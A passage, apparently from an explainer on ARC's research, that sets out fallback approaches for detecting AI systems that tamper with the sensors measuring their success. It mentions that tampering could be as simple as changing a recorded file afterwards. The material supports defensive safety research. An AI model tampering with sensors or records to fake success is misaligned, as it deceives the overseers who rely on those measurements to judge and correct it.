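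ARC suggests three alternatives in case the conjecture fails. Engineers could make the sensors so secure and numerous that tampering would be harder than doing the intended task. They could also use other AI systems to look for weaknesses, and they could treat anything suspicious in the records as a possible sign of tampering. But safety would depend on the defenders remaining stronger than the most capable systems. It would also depend on what the system learned to predict, because if it predicts whatever ends up in a file in a data centre, tampering only requires changing the file afterwards.

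A less demanding alternative is to make the sensors secure enough that a system could tamper with them only by aiming to. Even if the part that predicts readings cannot distinguish tampering from success, the part that proposes actions might have to, and inspectors could look for the difference there. ARC considers this step difficult because a system might be able to propose successful plans without distinguishing the two.

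The remaining alternative starts from the idea that it would be strange for a system to tamper skilfully with sensors without knowing it. Researchers could try to define this knowledge precisely and design methods that detect any tampering the system knows about. They would then have to check that the system understands its situation, for example by monitoring how hard it is for the system to answer questions about what is happening around it.
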